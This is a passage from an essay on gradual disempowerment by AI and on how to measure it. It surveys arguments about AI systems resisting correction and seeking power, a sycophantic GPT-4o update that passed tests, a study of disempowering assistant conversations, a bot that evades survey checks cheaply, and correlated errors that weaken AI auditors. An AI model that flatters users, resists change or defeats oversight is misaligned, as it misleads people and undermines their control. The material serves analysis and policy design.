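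Dantzig's case is easy because he could read the menu before he ate anything. Carl Shulman's argument in the comments on *What failure looks like* applies to harder cases. He thinks a halfway outcome, in which people keep partial control, would be unstable. If people have AI systems that broadly do what they want, they will use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulation by feeds that maximise clicks, but people who have lost the power to do that will go on to lose almost all control. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, doubted that advanced AI would favour measurable goals at all. Christiano agreed that this tendency belongs to present methods and not to AI in general. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

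Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, thought the original post left unclear why people couldn't stop the trend in time, and suggested several reasons. Competition may push each company or country to keep using systems that harm everyone, and people who profit from the systems may capture the regulators. The evidence may be ambiguous, because the clearest indicators are the ones the systems improve. Society may come to depend on the systems, or the systems may resist being changed. Clarke found a precedent in New Zealand, where each Maori chief needed guns once his rivals had them. Trade with the British made the Maori better off at first, but they later lost much of the control over their future.

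Critics reply that competition, captured regulators and ambiguous evidence all exist today, and that people eventually overcome them. They argue that only resistance by the AI systems themselves would clearly make the damage permanent. Christiano has largely accepted this, and thinks the problem would become locked in mainly through AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't roll back the changes because almost everyone "doing anything in the world", meaning AI systems, would not want them to.

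Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over institutions even if AI systems don't resist human control. In their account, institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to please its citizens, as is already the case in some states that live on oil revenue. People also couldn't rely on one institution to correct another. Companies that gained by replacing workers would spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion. If a government redistributed the wealth, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them.

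*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This comes close to assuming what the accounts need to show, because people who noticed the harm might interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism is therefore better used to explain why stopping would require sacrifices than to prove that nobody would stop. But metric drift can do great damage without being permanent. Midlife death rates among white Americans had been rising for well over a decade before the trend became widely known, even though nothing was acting to prevent its discovery.

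### Three recorded cases

No recorded case of AI-driven drift is society-wide, but three smaller ones show parts of the mechanism. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main *language model* (a system that generates text) behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the update, reports that the model had done well on the company's standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable test results and user response.

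One probable cause of the flattery was a change in training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this had weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check. It began withdrawing the update within days and promised that doubts like the testers' could block future releases even when the numbers looked good. The correction was quick because a huge number of people could read the answers and one company could restore the old version. A harm spread thinly across many institutions would be harder to see, and no single company could reverse it.

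Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a slower harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages, including instructions on when to send them, and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

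Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings alone could make it more disempowering while its approval figures improved.

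Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New models came out that month, but the mix of users who leave feedback may also have changed. The study mostly measures the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether users' lives got worse. Some users may also have good reason to be satisfied, since people sometimes want to defer to advice.

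The third case is software, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. At the 180% figure, activity rises from 100 to 280 while releases rise from 100 to 130, so releases per unit of activity fall by more than half. A manager who measured output by the amount of code written would report that it had nearly tripled.

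Downloads are an imperfect check on this. An improved program may serve its existing users better without attracting new ones, and nobody outside a company downloads the tools it builds for its own staff. Users may also take time to find new software. The result shows an indicator of work rising much faster than people's use of that work, though it doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

### Survey answers written by machines

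Population surveys revealed the fall in young people's wellbeing and the gap in the police figures, so corrupted survey data would affect every institution they are used to check. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested how easily AI could corrupt online surveys. He built a program that adopts an invented person's age, education and politics and answers consistently with them. It also imitates human reading times and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks for careless or automated respondents and cost about five cents per completed survey.

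Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. So few were needed because the race was close. In a hypothetical poll of 1,000 people that splits 510 to 490, adding 21 false answers for the trailing candidate would put that candidate ahead and cost about a dollar.

An average life satisfaction score is harder to move, but a determined organisation could still hide a serious fall. Suppose people's true average drops from 7 to 6.5. If machines supply a fifth of the answers and always give a 9, the survey average stays at 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.

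Westwood showed what is possible but did not measure how often it happens. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that about a third of participants on a popular research platform admitted to using a language model to help with open-ended questions. These were mostly real people taking a shortcut, which is a different problem from invented respondents. Their opinions may still be their own, but their written answers become more alike and less useful for discovering unexpected complaints. Neither study shows what share of respondents in commercial panels is fully automated.

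Online panels of volunteers were unreliable even before this. In December 2023, one such panel appeared to show that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. The Pew Research Center asked its own panel, recruited by random selection from home addresses, the same question and found 3%. Pew reported the comparison in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) and blamed people who click through surveys carelessly for money.

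A probability sample gives much better protection than a volunteer panel because the researchers choose whom to ask. Someone can enrol a thousand automated respondents in a volunteer panel, but can't make a statistical office send letters to a thousand invented addresses. The person who receives the letter can still let a language model fill in an online form, so face-to-face interviews offer the most protection. They are also the most expensive method, and statistical offices facing falling response rates are moving more of their surveys online. An office that does so could keep a small face-to-face sample and watch for differences between its results and the online ones.

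### Auditors with the same blind spots

If AI makes institutions harder to understand, auditors could use several AI models to examine them, but the models can catch each other's mistakes only to the extent that those mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

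*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models marking other models' work favoured those whose mistakes resembled their own, giving them higher marks. This is probably because companies train their models on much of the same text by similar methods.

These results come from tests and older models, so they don't give an error rate for an audit of hospital records, for example. But they show that adding AI auditors, like adding reviewers to *Doing Business*, may help less than expected because the auditors can all fail on the same cases.

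A more useful comparison is between AI auditors and people who examine a random sample of the same cases in full. If the two disagree, investigators can find out which is right. If people re-examine only the cases the AI auditors flag, they will never learn what the auditors miss.

### Cheaper interviews and wider searches

AI also makes some checks feasible for the first time. Sharma and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million private conversations, which they could not have asked people to read. Clio has a model summarise and group conversations so that researchers can study the patterns without seeing what individual users wrote. However, the study depended on Anthropic's records, and an outside auditor would have needed the company's permission to use them.

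The same method could improve audits like the one inspectors carried out on police crime recording in 2014. For many forces, they had only about 100 crimes each. With 10,000 from each force, the margin of error would be a tenth as large. But a larger sample wouldn't correct the error if a model repeatedly misjudged one kind of call, such as calls from victims who were afraid to describe what had happened, so inspectors would still need to listen to some recordings themselves.

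Interviews may be the more valuable addition. A questionnaire can find only the harms listed in it, which is why the victim survey in England and Wales missed fraud for so long. An open interview can follow up an unexpected complaint, but human interviewers are expensive. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from interviews its model conducted with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. Thousands of such interviews could have revealed the extra paperwork that ten invented institutions each passed to the public, even if no one had listed paperwork as a category.

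Anthropic recruited its professionals through online platforms for paid tasks, where the kind of respondent Westwood describes could also sign up. A statistical office could avoid this risk by inviting a probability sample of people to the interview. It would also have to publish the interviewer's instructions and keep the model fixed between rounds, because a new model might ask different follow-up questions and so change the answers.

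### Measuring people's influence

All of these checks measure how people fare. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. If they are right, that influence might decline while incomes and life satisfaction are still rising, so measuring it would give an earlier warning.

| Proposed measure | Who could collect it | How it could mislead | Work so far |
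|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of GDP | Statistical offices | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI | Long-running official series |
| AI's share of GDP | Statistical offices, using company data | Companies decide what to call AI | Surveys of adoption only |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Company auditors, statistical offices | Managers approve decisions without reading them | No established series |
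| Spending by AI without supervision | Banks, payment companies | A nominal approval counts as supervision | No established series |
| AI's share of widely read or watched content | Platforms, outside researchers | Light editing defeats detection | Studies of web articles |
| Close relationships with AI | Household surveys, AI companies | People conceal them; companies control the records | Surveys; studies of single services |
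| Complexity of laws | Anyone with the texts | Details move into regulations | Academic studies |
| AI in courts, policy and security | Parliaments, public auditors | Agencies omit or relabel uses | Partial public inventories |
| Effect of voters' wishes on policy | Political scientists | AI may shape the wishes too | Disputed academic studies |

The workers' share of GDP is the easiest measure to start with. Kulveit and colleagues note that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. A company can't easily distort it, because it comes from accounts and tax records that serve other purposes. But it would not distinguish AI from other kinds of capital, so they also want AI's share measured separately.

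Official figures are still far from that. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects the available series and concludes that no single indicator captures the change. Its Eurostat figures show that 20.0% of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. These figures count a firm that uses AI to translate letters the same as one that lets AI choose suppliers and set prices, so they give little information about whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

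A count of corporate decisions would be more relevant but much easier to game. A manager who approves a thousand recommendations and changes five may be supervising an excellent system, or may have stopped reading them. An auditor could tell which by inserting 20 deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the manager rejects, but only if the company agreed to this or the law required it.

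Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue generated by AI and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but these remedies could also create pressure to game the count. Either policy would give companies a financial or legal reason to describe a machine's decision as a person's. A government that adopted them would need a separate measure for research that didn't determine anyone's tax bill.

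For culture, the words "widely consumed" matter because a count of everything published would overstate AI's influence on readers. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a detection program on a sample of 65,000 web articles and estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of the newest ones, but a much smaller share of those that appeared prominently in Google's results. Platforms have the viewing figures needed for a better estimate, but they also have an interest in the result.

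Relationships with AI are harder to observe from outside. Sharma and colleagues found users who gave Claude titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Their study covered only one company's service, so it can't show how common this is in the population. A household survey could measure that if people answered honestly. As with domestic abuse, more people might answer honestly in private than to an interviewer.

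Researchers can measure the complexity of laws from public texts. *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (Katz and colleagues, 2020) found that American and German federal legislation grew substantially between 1994 and 2018, before AI could have contributed much. A further increase would be hard to attribute to AI without knowing how much of the drafting it had done. Complexity is also only a proxy for whether people can understand the law. A better test would be to give ordinary readers a new statute and a few practical questions, and see how many they answer correctly without AI.

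Governments hold most of the information about their own use of AI. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses for 2024, but the public inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Kulveit and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI in security forces, because the ability of soldiers and police officers to refuse orders is one of the limits on a government's power. A parliamentary committee or public auditor with access to secret material could count these uses and publish totals.

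The most important of these questions is whether voters still influence policy, and political scientists were arguing about it long before modern AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the wishes of average and wealthy Americans and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics answered that the two groups usually want the same thing, so average citizens often get their way even if they aren't the cause. Because researchers disagree about how much influence voters had in the 1990s, they will struggle to agree on how much of it AI has removed. Repeating the same calculation every few years could still reveal a change.

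Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these measures often have no outside reference point, and that nobody yet knows how to distinguish AI that helps people act from AI that displaces them. A fall in human involvement isn't always a loss. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but, with satellite positioning, still controls where to go. Anyone using the measures would also need evidence of what people want and whether they get it.

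Some of them also need a baseline soon. A survey that first asks managers in 2030 how many decisions they leave to AI won't show how much that number has changed since 2026, and their memories would be a poor substitute.
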